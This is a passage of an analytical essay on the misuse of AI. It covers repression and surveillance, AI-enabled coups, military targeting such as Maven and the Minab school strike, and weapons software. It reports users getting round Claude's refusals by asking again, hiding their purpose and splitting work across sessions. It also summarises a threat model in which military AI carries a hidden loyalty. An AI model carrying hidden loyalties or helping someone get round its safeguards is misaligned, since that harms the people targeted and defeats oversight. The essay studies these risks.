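Every stage of defence takes longer in biology than in computing. A company may notice a network intrusion within minutes from unusual traffic, but a person infected with a virus can pass it on before feeling ill, and doctors may mistake the first cases for flu. A new disease may have reached several countries by the time anyone identifies it.

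Vaccines show most clearly why biological defences are slower to deploy than software patches. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within two days. British regulators authorised the first fully tested vaccine, made by Pfizer and BioNTech, in December. That was exceptionally fast, but it still took almost eleven months, and the world then needed billions of doses. A software patch can be copied at almost no cost, whereas each dose of vaccine has to be made in a factory and delivered to a clinic, and the patient may refuse it.

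AI could speed up vaccine design, but for COVID-19 that stage took only days. Trials and manufacturing took most of the time, and better software shortens those stages much less. Hospitals in many countries also ran short of masks and gowns in early 2020 because factories could not expand production fast enough. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) warns that technical solutions are not guaranteed to arrive in time for the problems that technology creates.

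Biological attackers face physical obstacles that hackers do not, which is partly why biological attacks are so rare. A slower defence therefore does not mean that these attackers are winning. But delay does more harm in a biological attack than in a cyberattack. A company can often restore stolen or damaged files from a backup, but a vaccine that arrives after eleven months cannot help people who died in the meantime.

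Some defences avoid the delay because they work against many diseases at once. Masks, ventilation and air filters protect people from airborne germs that nobody has identified yet, so an attacker gains less by choosing an unusual one. Bostrom recommends developing protective technologies, such as air filtration and outbreak monitoring, faster than dangerous ones, a principle he calls differential technological development. To help against a fast-moving disease, the filters and monitoring systems have to be in place before the outbreak begins.

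## Oppressive use by governments

Software patches and air filters help protect people from attackers their government also wants to stop, but do little to protect them from the government itself. The amount of work repression takes has done much to protect people from oppressive governments. Someone has to collect information about the population, read it, decide who is a threat, find those people and arrest them. Each step requires paid staff, who may be slow, careless or unwilling, so most governments have been able to watch only some people.

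Earlier technologies made parts of government oppression easier. Population registers helped Nazi officials find people, and radio helped the organisers of the Rwandan genocide recruit killers. The East German secret police, by contrast, watched citizens mostly by hand, which required many people.

### Registers and punched cards

Dutch municipalities kept a card listing each resident's address and religion for ordinary purposes such as taxes and elections. In January 1941 the German occupiers ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register, and about 160,000 people did. Jacob Lentz, the civil servant who ran the national inspectorate of registers, designed an identity card that was very hard to forge. The Nazis murdered about 102,000 of the roughly 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands.

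The Nazis killed 73 percent of Jews in the Netherlands, compared with about 40 percent in Belgium and 25 percent in France. In *The Dark Side of Numbers* (2001), William Seltzer and Margo Anderson suggest that the Dutch population registration system helps explain the difference. But the SS also had more power in the Netherlands, and Jews in France could flee to a zone that Germany did not occupy until November 1942. The researcher Marnix Croes found that survival rates varied widely between Dutch municipalities, although all kept similar registers.

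The role of punched cards in Nazi persecution is disputed. Herman Hollerith, an American engineer, built machines to count the cards for the 1890 US census, and offices later used similar machines for payrolls and pensions. IBM's German subsidiary supplied the machines to the Nazi state, which used them to process its censuses, including one in 1939 that asked about people's grandparents. In *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001), the journalist Edwin Black argues that the machines made the persecution much faster and more thorough. Many historians think he exaggerates, because most of the victims lived in Poland and the Soviet Union, where the killers seldom needed punched cards to find them.

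In July 1942 the Paris police set out to arrest about 27,000 Jews, using a card index that clerks had compiled by hand. They caught about 13,000 in the main round-up. Many of the others escaped because of warnings, some of which came from policemen. The police could look up addresses in the index, but they still needed thousands of officers to make the arrests, and a few of those officers undermined the operation.

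### The Stasi

The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, relied mainly on staff and informers drawn from the population to watch East Germans. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff for a population of 16.4 million, or one for every 180 people. It is usually estimated to have had about 189,000 informers as well, which would mean that one person in 59 was either on its staff or informing for it, although the historian Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk thinks there were far fewer informers. The surviving files fill more than 100 kilometres of shelves.

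The Stasi's surveillance did not save the East German government. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The Stasi had informers throughout the opposition, and thousands of police and soldiers were standing by. But some members of the workers' militia had refused to turn out, the leadership in Berlin gave no clear order, and the local commanders held back. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

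### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

Between April and July 1994, hardliners in Rwanda's Hutu-led government organised the murder of at least 500,000 people from the Tutsi minority. Local courts later prosecuted about 509,000 people for taking part, including about 77,000 for organised violence, mostly in militias.

Few Rwandans had newspapers or televisions, so most relied on radio for news. RTLM, a station founded in 1993 by politicians close to the government, called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to kill them. It also made clear that the authorities would not punish anyone who did.

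Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how many people took part because of these broadcasts. Simply comparing places with and without reception would be misleading, because the station may have put its transmitters where people already favoured violence. But Rwanda is very hilly, and whether a hill happens to block the signal to a particular village is close to random. He calculated what share of each of 1,065 villages could receive RTLM, then compared villages within the same district while allowing for their altitude and their distance from the transmitter. In simplified form, the equation is:

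log(people prosecuted) = β × share of village with reception + village characteristics + district effect

Participation in the genocide was higher in villages with better reception of a station that called for it. An increase in reception of one standard deviation, a typical difference between villages, raised participation by 12 to 13 percent. Another station, which did not call for genocide, had no such effect.

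In total, Yanagizawa-Drott attributed the participation of about 51,000 people to RTLM, or 10 percent of those prosecuted. The share was larger in the militias, where his estimates imply that about 22,000 of 77,000 members joined because of the station, 16,000 of them through the influence of neighbouring villages that had reception.

Interviews with perpetrators suggest that radio played a smaller role. Straus's *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* describes a survey of 210 of them in 15 prisons. Of the 176 who answered whether radio had led them to take part, about 85 percent said it had not, and nobody named it as the main reason. Most had joined after an official, a local leader or a group of violent men recruited them in person. Straus also points out that most of the killing took place before the most extreme broadcasts in the surviving transcripts, though these are far from complete.

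These findings are closer than they look. About 15 percent of the perpetrators said radio did influence them, which is not far from an estimate of 10 percent. If the broadcasts incited a few militia leaders who then recruited their neighbours, most participants could truthfully say that radio had not influenced them.

FIRE, an American free-speech organisation with a stake in the question, raises another objection in *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*. Rwandans often gathered to listen in places with good reception, so the share of a village with a signal may not accurately measure how many people heard the station. Adding reception to the statistical model also barely improved its predictions of where violence occurred. This makes the estimate of 10 percent less certain, but a cause that accounts for a tenth of the violence might not improve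 predictions much anyway.

Radio has helped Rwandans as well. In an experiment published in 2009, the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck found that a radio drama about reconciliation changed listeners' sense of how people ought to behave but did little to change their personal beliefs. Even if the radio station RTLM did everything its critics claim, the organisers of the genocide still needed hundreds of thousands of people to carry it out.

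### What a model can read and find

Language models can do much of the reading that the Stasi needed people to do. In *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), Anthropic tested models on files of invented social media posts from two fictional protest movements, in Mexico City and Kolkata. A typical file had about 37,000 words and would take a person about 2.5 hours to read. Claude Mythos Preview produced a complete assessment of one in about 11 minutes.

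A person would need 25,000 hours just to read 10,000 such files, or 12.5 staff-years of 2,000 hours each. The model would need about 1,830 hours, but a government could run 100 copies at once and finish within a day. Anthropic argues that cost has protected people from this kind of scrutiny more than secrecy has, because much of the information is already online, on sale or held by governments.

The models had to work out which accounts on different platforms belonged to the same person, then classify each person as a target, a close associate or irrelevant. Mythos Preview did best at both tasks. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, linked accounts about as well as Mythos Preview in the easy and medium cases, but fell behind when the files contained more irrelevant material and people hid their identities better. The invented posts were repetitive and not fully realistic, so Anthropic treats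 the results as a comparison between models rather than a measure of how they would do on real people. A fast model can also be inaccurate and wrongly link many people to a protest.

Other tests used real data. Given 6,000 public photographs with the location data removed, Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 km and placed 23.7 percent of them within 1 km. The best players of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing where a street scene is, have a median error of 151 km, but the comparison is rough because they saw different pictures and could move around in the scene. Kimi K3 had a median error of 385 km but placed 16.7 percent of the photographs within 1 km. The share of close guesses may matter more than the median error to a government trying to find people, because the government can ignore the failures if it can recognise them.

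Anthropic asked models to find the homes of 1,697 Twitter users from one week of posts from 2010. The best models had a median error of about 20 km. At least one of the six models reliably placed 135 users, or 8 percent, within 1 km of home. Of these, 95 had mentioned something obvious, such as a street or a student residence, and 17 could be located from their slang or their mentions of local events or sports teams. The other 23 were probably lucky guesses.

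A circle with a radius of 1 km can contain thousands of homes in a city, so these tests are far from showing that the models can identify someone's home. But Anthropic limited the models' searches to protect the users' privacy, and thinks the models would do better without those limits. A police force would also have phone records and identity registers, which the models lacked.

### Surveillance in Mali, China and Iran

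A consultant in Mali built a platform, Lakana 360, for the state intelligence service. It draws on call records, text messages and voice calls from all three of the country's mobile operators. Anthropic says the platform can recognise a person's voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, infer secret meetings and match people against the national biometric register. An officer can enter any phone number and, without a warrant, get a dossier written by a language model.

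Claude did the work of a team of engineers here, but did not itself read anyone's messages. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Mali's security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists. Anthropic does not show that the platform has led to any particular arrest, but a customer like Mali's government could not easily have built such a system before.

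China's security services always had enough staff, and AI mostly saved them office work. According to Anthropic, a religious affairs intelligence unit that once had many teams of analysts has shrunk to a single office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. One operator there had Claude compile files on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan Buddhists and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Each file had a section for scandals and other information that could be used as leverage over the person.

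A municipal cyber police unit used Claude to query a government surveillance database and automate its daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. A local state security bureau used Claude in much the same way to report on dissidents abroad, and wrote a manual telling staff how to make Claude act as an intelligence analyst. The bureau also asked Claude for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver and for details of Uyghur cultural venues in Turkey.

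Some of these uses were small in scale. A contractor apparently working for the Chinese government had Claude process between 15 and a little over 30 news articles a day, which one clerk could have read. In the operation to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria, Claude supplied a scarcer skill, fluency in the local Arabic dialect. The operator spoke no Arabic, so Claude drafted his messages and translated the replies as they arrived.

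The two Iranian units shared no code or staff, but both fed a central system called Arman. Each person's file in Arman covers their beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and has a tab marked "action". One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It used Claude to build a new interface for Arman and to analyse 155,216 tweets, from which it picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other unit, based in Qom, used Claude to help build a browser extension that looked like a tool for prayer times but collected the identities of social media users.

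Claude refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but helped with much of the software. The code for a case-management system looks similar whether the cases are dissidents or hospital patients. Anthropic banned all 16 accounts. It reported much more about the work officials saved than about what happened to the people in their files.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

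Research on facial recognition, an earlier kind of AI, gives better evidence of the effects. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether local police in China buy facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether the technology reduces unrest. It combines almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats.

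The police did buy more. Their basic equation compares each prefecture (an administrative area below the province) with itself over time:

facial-recognition contracts next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls

When unrest rose by one standard deviation, contracts rose by about 0.2 standard deviations as a result. Based on the study's averages, that is roughly 18 more incidents leading to 0.7 more contracts, when a typical prefecture signed 1.7 a quarter. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

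Unrest and police spending might both rise for some other reason, such as economic change. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but gives the police no obvious reason to buy software. They predicted unrest from the weather combined with whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day. This predicted unrest had an even larger effect on purchases, about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

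Beraja and colleagues used the weather again to test whether facial recognition suppresses unrest. Weather that would normally bring people onto the streets led to less unrest in prefectures where the police had already bought more of the technology. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect. This is fairly strong evidence, but it relies on news reports, so a similar pattern would appear if the police had become better at keeping protests out of the news. The researchers reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest.

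Police agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer officers, and a larger share of those hired were skilled desk staff. This is the most direct sign that AI reduces the labour needed for repression. Within two years of its first contract with a police agency in an area with unrest, a facial recognition firm was producing about 49 percent more software, including commercial products, and was about three times as likely to start exporting. Some of those products are clearly useful, such as a tool for finding lost children.

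Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. Their follow-up study, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest. Those imports coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyers' political institutions, but the study does not show that they caused it. Nobody seems to have done similar research on language models, which governments have used for repression for only a few years.

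### Does AI remove the need for willing helpers?

Some people worry that AI could remove a limit on rulers' power as well as make repression cheaper. A ruler who needs many helpers has to keep them loyal and avoid orders they would refuse. If AI did the helpers' work, he might no longer have to do either.

The argument starts from the claim that rulers depend on cooperation, and history supports this claim fairly well. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), found that 53 percent of major nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26 percent of violent ones. They think nonviolent campaigns succeed more often partly because they win over soldiers and officials more easily.

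The argument also assumes that helpers sometimes refuse. Some of the Paris police did, but most did their job, and so did Lentz and most other Dutch officials. In Rwanda hundreds of thousands of people took part in the genocide, some because they feared what would happen if they refused. The need for helpers therefore does little to protect an unpopular minority. It protects people better when they are numerous or the helpers sympathise with them, as in Leipzig.

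AI can already replace many of the people a government needs to read, translate, write reports and build software, as the cases in Mali and China show. But it cannot yet arrest anyone, and its bad leads create more work for the officers who do. If a system that monitors 25 million SIM cards wrongly flags one in a thousand, and officers spend ten hours checking each of those 25,000 cases, they need 250,000 hours, or 125 staff-years. A government can avoid this work by not checking, but then innocent people suffer for its mistakes. It can also frighten many people with phone calls, which take far less labour than arrests.

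Finally, a government that uses AI for repression needs the AI to comply. Claude turned down some of the worst requests, including one for help with covert interrogation, so a hosted model can get in the way of some oppressive uses. But the user at the Chinese police academy got round a refusal by asking again, and a government can avoid the problem altogether by running an open-weight model or training its own. A model that refuses also usually just stops working on the task, whereas a clerk who objects to an order can warn the victims or talk to a journalist.

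AI can add only so much in states that already repress people effectively without it. The Stasi kept files on millions of people with paper and tape recorders, and North Korea does not need language models to control its population. But the cost of repression still matters elsewhere. Few countries could afford one security officer for every 180 people, and a poor government can now get some of the same results from one consultant using AI. Rich police states can use the savings to watch people who were not worth the effort before, including those living abroad.

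In a 2021 study of Chinese counties, the political scientist Xu Xu found that where digital surveillance expanded, the authorities arrested more political activists and spent less on public goods. Apparently, once they could identify their opponents, they had less reason to keep everyone else content. In theory, more precise surveillance could instead make repression milder, by letting the police catch a few opponents without arresting whole groups.

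Dissidents can also use AI to translate, organise, and check videos of police violence, and research has linked social media to the growth of protest movements in many countries. But governments have phone networks, identity registers and prisons, so the same model is more useful to them. Opposition groups may also misuse AI. Anthropic found people linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, using Claude to profile individuals inside Iran by city, job and arrest history. They also copied a real activist's writing style from about 8,400 of his posts and held political conversations in his name. Chenoweth has reported that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent campaigns have succeeded since 2010, a much lower rate than before. Chenoweth gives several reasons, including changes in how movements organise, so digital repression is only part of the explanation.

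The expense of surveillance limits how much governments can watch people, and on balance AI weakens this protection. So far, AI has had much less effect on the protection people get when police and soldiers refuse to act.

### AI-assisted seizures of power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, argues that plotters might not need the support of soldiers and officials if AI systems controlled many weapons and did much of the government's work. People who seize power illegally have always needed soldiers to follow them and officials to keep the country running. In August 1991 the leaders of the Soviet army, the KGB and the interior ministry all joined a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, but it collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

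Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. Someone who helps build military AI could give it a loyalty that stays secret until the coup. Or a small group, perhaps inside an AI company, could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, hack and persuade on a scale that nobody else could match.

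Needing fewer people would also make a plot easier to hide. Suppose each person who knows about it has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that n people all keep the secret is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 0.7 percent for 500 people and about 90 percent for ten. Real people influence each other, so the true numbers would differ, but a small group would still find it much easier to keep quiet.

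No such coup has happened, and the argument depends on conditions that do not yet exist. Armed forces still consist mainly of people, and a government would have to hand much of their work to AI before AI could replace them in a coup. Other companies and governments would also have AI, and could use it to discover or resist the plot. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K3 was not far behind the best models at several tasks, which suggests that a large lead is hard to keep. The lack of such a lead would make it harder for one company to seize power, but would do little to stop a head of state who already controls the army.

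Secret loyalties also have a practical weakness, because someone has to design them and other engineers might notice. But the public would then be relying on a few technical staff instead of thousands of soldiers, and those staff would have to find a hidden instruction that current methods may not reveal. Davidson and colleagues also point out that a government could automate its forces gradually for ordinary reasons, such as saving money or keeping up with rivals, without anyone planning a coup. Whoever held office later would then have the opportunity to stage one.

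## When military use is misuse

An army plainly misuses its weapons when it turns them on its own citizens to keep a ruler in power. Misuse of AI in a war against another country is harder to identify, because states may lawfully use force and soldiers may lawfully kill enemy soldiers. Calling a use of AI in such a war malicious therefore requires some view of which violence is unlawful.

### Three tests

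One test of misuse is whether an attack breaks the laws of war, which bind both sides regardless of how the war began. The principle of distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Necessity allows only the force needed for a legitimate military purpose. Attackers must also take feasible precautions, such as checking that a target is what they think it is.

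Another test is whether the war itself is lawful. The UN Charter of 1945 forbids states from using force against each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. By this test, everything an aggressor's army does with AI to fight the war is misuse, however carefully it picks its targets.

Some people would also count an attack as misuse if no person adequately judged whether to make it. No treaty on autonomous weapons requires such judgment yet, despite years of negotiations. American military policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not specify what levels are appropriate.

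These tests can give different results within the same war. Suppose one country invades another without justification. An invading officer carefully checks that a building is a barracks and then destroys it. He has obeyed the laws of war and used his judgement, but the war itself is unlawful. The defenders, whose war is lawful, then shell a crowded city to frighten its inhabitants, which breaks the rule of distinction. Later, one of their drones finds and destroys a tank in open country. The attack hits a military target in a lawful war, but no human judged whether to carry it out.

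Lawyers deliberately keep the conduct of a war separate from the decision to start it. If the law treated an invading soldier as a criminal whatever he did, he would have less reason to spare civilians. The laws of war are also easier for soldiers and engineers to apply because they concern what an attack hits, not why the war began. But an aggressor can obey these laws, so a company deciding whether to sell AI to a government also has to consider what the war is for.

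There are two arguments for requiring human judgement. The practical argument is that a person may notice a mistake, but this argument would fail if machines made fewer mistakes than people. The moral argument is that a machine should never decide to kill someone, however few mistakes it makes.

### From balloons to bombers

Armies turned the aeroplane, a general-purpose civilian invention, into a weapon faster than governments could agree on rules for it. In 1899, before anyone had flown one, governments meeting at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons and similar craft. An American delegate, Captain William Crozier, had asked for a time limit because he thought later aircraft might strike accurately enough to shorten battles and save lives.

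In 1907, governments renewed a ban on dropping explosives from the air, but Germany, France and several other powers did not join. In November 1911, less than eight years after the Wright brothers' first flight, the Italian pilot Giulio Gavotti dropped small bombs by hand on Ottoman positions in Libya. German airships and aeroplanes killed about 1,400 people in Britain during the First World War.

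In 1923 a commission of jurists finished a draft code for air warfare that would have limited bombing to military objectives and forbidden raids meant to terrorise civilians. Governments never adopted it. Delegates to a disarmament conference in the early 1930s discussed abolishing bombers but worried that any country with airliners could turn them into bombers.

When the Second World War began, President Franklin Roosevelt asked the warring governments not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed. German bombers later killed more than 40,000 people in Britain. British raids on Hamburg in July 1943 killed roughly as many in just over a week, and American firebombs killed perhaps 100,000 in Tokyo in a single night in March 1945, months before the atomic bomb. The Nuremberg tribunal convicted no German leader of bombing cities, which the Allies had done on a larger scale. Until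 1977, 66 years after Gavotti dropped the first bombs from an airplane, no treaty expressly forbade armies to treat a whole city as one target.

Lawyers saw the problem early. They had a ban on bombing from the air before the aeroplane existed, and a detailed code 16 years before the Second World War. But governments accepted limits when such bombing was useless and dropped them once it became useful. The 1899 ban also applied to a particular kind of machine, whereas the 1977 rule limits what an attacker may hit by any means, so it already covers an attack planned with AI. AI does change how much time people spend checking the target.

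### AI in targeting

AI has moved from companies to armies, as aircraft did. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) contrasts this with GPS, which began as a military system. It also notes that Ukraine has used image-analysis software to follow Russian troops and to identify suspected war criminals.

The best-documented military system is the United States' Maven. Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to find objects in drone footage automatically. Its successor, the Maven Smart System from the data company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence to propose targets. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude ranks targets inside Maven and drafts a legal justification for each strike. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that,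 according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons in its 2026 air campaign against Iran.

On 28 February, the first day of that campaign, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The most detailed account of the error is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which other outlets credit to Bloomberg. It relies on unnamed officials involved in a Pentagon investigation whose report was still unpublished in September.

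The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound. By 2017 walls separated it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not linked to the main targeting database. The site was therefore entered into Maven as a military facility, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, adds that intelligence staff, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the target, all confident that the old classification was right.

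Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault. Maven had cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff by about 90 percent. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the school.

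Those cuts could make checking sites much slower. As a rough estimate, if one person needs an hour to compare a site's file with recent satellite pictures, checking 1,000 sites would take ten people two and a half working weeks and one person about six months. The final planning took only days, but Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, suggests that the compound had probably been on an American list for much longer, so someone could have checked it earlier.

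The former officials whom Albergotti interviewed blame people for the error. He argues that software would probably have caught it by comparing old and new images, and that even an internet search might have been enough. The officials are right that people made the original mistake, since the classification was older than Maven. But the AI system still contributed, because it let planners handle more targets than they could check, and some trusted it to do a check it did not do.

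The Minab strike also shows why the choice of test matters. In September a UN fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and one on a sports hall in Lamerd were war crimes (Le Poidevin, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). The mission found a "mental element of recklessness", according to Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children*. The legal scholar Gabor Rona thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case (*Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, 2026). American officials say the United States does not target civilians.

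The same mission had said in March that the American and Israeli attacks, and Iran's retaliation, violated the UN Charter (Le Poidevin, 2026). If so, even an accurate strike on the naval base next door would have been misuse under the unlawful-war test. The result is less certain under the human-judgement test. Several people reviewed the school, which is enough if the test only requires people to be involved. But their judgement was not adequate if "adequate" means that they had the time and information to find a mistake. The second reading is better, because under the first a signature would satisfy the test.

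In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published interviews with Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender, which they said had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. At that rate, it would have wrongly marked up to 3,700 people. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

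### Does military AI protect civilians?

Some advocates of military AI argue, like Crozier, that better aim will save lives, and the mechanism is plausible. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. Palantir has added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. According to a single unnamed person familiar with the work, the feature has already caught some anomalies.

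The record so far does not support the claim. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where American forces introduced it in December 2017. Harm increased afterward, but President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes there that March, so the increase may have had little to do with AI. Most of the relevant records are also secret.

Shabibi describes another case, from the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that American staff had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two farm workers were killed and a third man lost an arm, although the US military rejected the survivor's claim. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the rule of distinction depends on who is inside, and detecting more vehicles does not establish that.

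AI might well make attacks safer for civilians if armies used the time it saves to check targets more thoroughly. In Iran the Americans used it to hit more targets, with fewer people assigned to protect civilians.

### Autonomous drones

On many Ukrainian attack drones, an operator selects the target and software steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, where jamming often cuts the video link. The operator still chooses what to attack, but may be unable to call off the attack if the link is lost. A drone that also chose its own targets would take that decision away from the operator. In 2021 a UN panel reported that armed drones capable of attacking without a link to an operator had been used in Libya the year before, but it did not establish that the drones had chosen anyone to kill on their own.

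Battlefield conditions limit automatic targeting. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that it catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. Maven appears to identify objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, according to Pentagon data. A drone with no operator would act on mistaken identifications that an analyst could discard.

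### Who can build weapons software

Until recently, an army or an arms company needed specialist engineers to write software that guides a weapon. Anthropic describes six cases from the past year in which people used Claude for conventional weapons work: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

The Yemeni cell was working on a guided rocket and two missile programmes, one with a stated goal of reaching more than 2,000 km. It used several copies of Claude in place of human programmers, with one writing code, another checking it and a third doing research. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests, but the cell hid its purpose and split the work between sessions. Its rocket test appears to have failed, since its members returned to Claude within hours to ask why. Anthropic found no evidence that they had fielded a working weapon. But they had already built simulation tools that work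 offline, so banning their accounts may not stop them.

A small team of Russian freelancers tried to build a swarm of attack drones, designed to let onboard software select targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. They trained part of the system on combat footage from Ukraine and loaded code onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report that the swarm flew. The team claimed to have government funding, which Anthropic could not verify, and used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work. The design fails the human-judgement test regardless of what the drones hit. If Russia used them in Ukraine, they would also serve a war that the UN General Assembly condemned as aggression in 2022.

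Some of the Chinese cases are harder to call misuse. One researcher built software for planning attacks on air defences and set its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Another user drafted a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to protect ships from torpedoes, which any navy may lawfully build. Anthropic banned both users for breaking its terms, but Claude also helps the American military choose targets, so the bans are not evidence that the work would fail any of the three tests.

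Anthropic says the people developing weapons already had the hardware and knew how to use it. Claude mainly did programming for them, much as it did for experienced hackers.

To find out what models can do without such users, Anthropic had them write software for a simulated drone that had to steer itself into a vehicle. Each model made 60 launches in each of nine settings and could revise its code between launches. Claude Opus 5 did best, hitting the vehicle in 20 percent of all its launches. It hit a parked, brightly coloured car in 80 percent of launches and a moving one in 47 percent, but a car in dull colours in only 8 percent. No model reliably hit cars that were camouflaged, dodging or surrounded by decoys.

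The open-weight model Kimi K3 had a success rate of 15 percent against the parked car and 1.6 percent overall. It did much better at dropping an object on a stationary target, landing it within five metres in 83 percent of flights. In a separate navigation test with GPS interference, Kimi K3 failed completely, and even Opus 5 missed its destination by more than five metres in most flights.

The 20 percent figure is an average over conditions the testers chose, so it does not predict how often such a drone would succeed in a war. The simulated pictures were simpler than real ones, which made the task easier in some ways, but camouflage worked better than it would in reality, and real drones can carry better cameras. Anthropic regards the scores as a minimum because the models had no internet access and no human partner. That is reasonable for the software but not for a finished weapon, which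 also needs parts, manufacturing and tests on real hardware. Anthropic did not compare the models with engineers working without AI, so the tests do not measure uplift.

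## Reckless use

The UN mission that investigated the Minab school strike found signs of recklessness. In criminal law, recklessness means more than carelessness. UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, defines a person as reckless if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". A negligent person fails to notice such a risk when he should have. Open Casebook explains that a prosecutor who charges reckless homicide must prove that the defendant was aware of the danger, while a charge of negligent homicide requires proof only that he should have been aware of it.

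The risk must be unjustifiable because people sometimes take serious risks for good reasons. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* gives the example of a surgeon, who may perform a very dangerous operation without being reckless if the patient has no safer option.

Suppose a clinic manager uses a chatbot to translate dosage instructions, and a patient takes the wrong dose because of a mistranslation. If the manager knew that chatbots make such mistakes and sent the instructions out anyway, she was reckless. If she didn't think of the danger but any competent manager would have, she was negligent. If she had a qualified translator check the text and he missed the error, she is probably blameless. The category of reckless use includes negligence because the patient suffers just as much and a check would have helped in both cases. The difference mainly affects how much blame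 the manager deserves.

### Why people skip the checks

A careless user usually gets the whole benefit of skipping a check but bears only part of the harm. Suppose a check costs *c* and has a probability *p* of preventing an error, which would cost the user *U* and other people *V*. The check is worth it to the user if

c < p × U

but worth it to everyone together if

c < p × (U + V)

If a check costs $100 and has a 1 percent chance of preventing an error that would cost the user $2,000 and others $50,000, it saves the user $20 on average and saves everyone, including the user, $520. A user who thinks only of his own costs will skip it.

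Competition makes reckless use worse. A company that holds back a product for another month of tests loses customers to rivals that don't, and if those rivals release untested products anyway, the delay protects the public less. Lawsuits and bad publicity discourage recklessness, but they work best when the harm is quick and easy to trace, and lead poisoning from car exhaust was slow and hard to trace.

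### Leaded petrol

According to Michigan Public (2021), researchers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that tetraethyl lead improved engine performance by stopping "knock", which is fuel igniting at the wrong moment. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and several scientists wrote to the company or the government to object. But the additive was cheap, and General Motors could patent its use.

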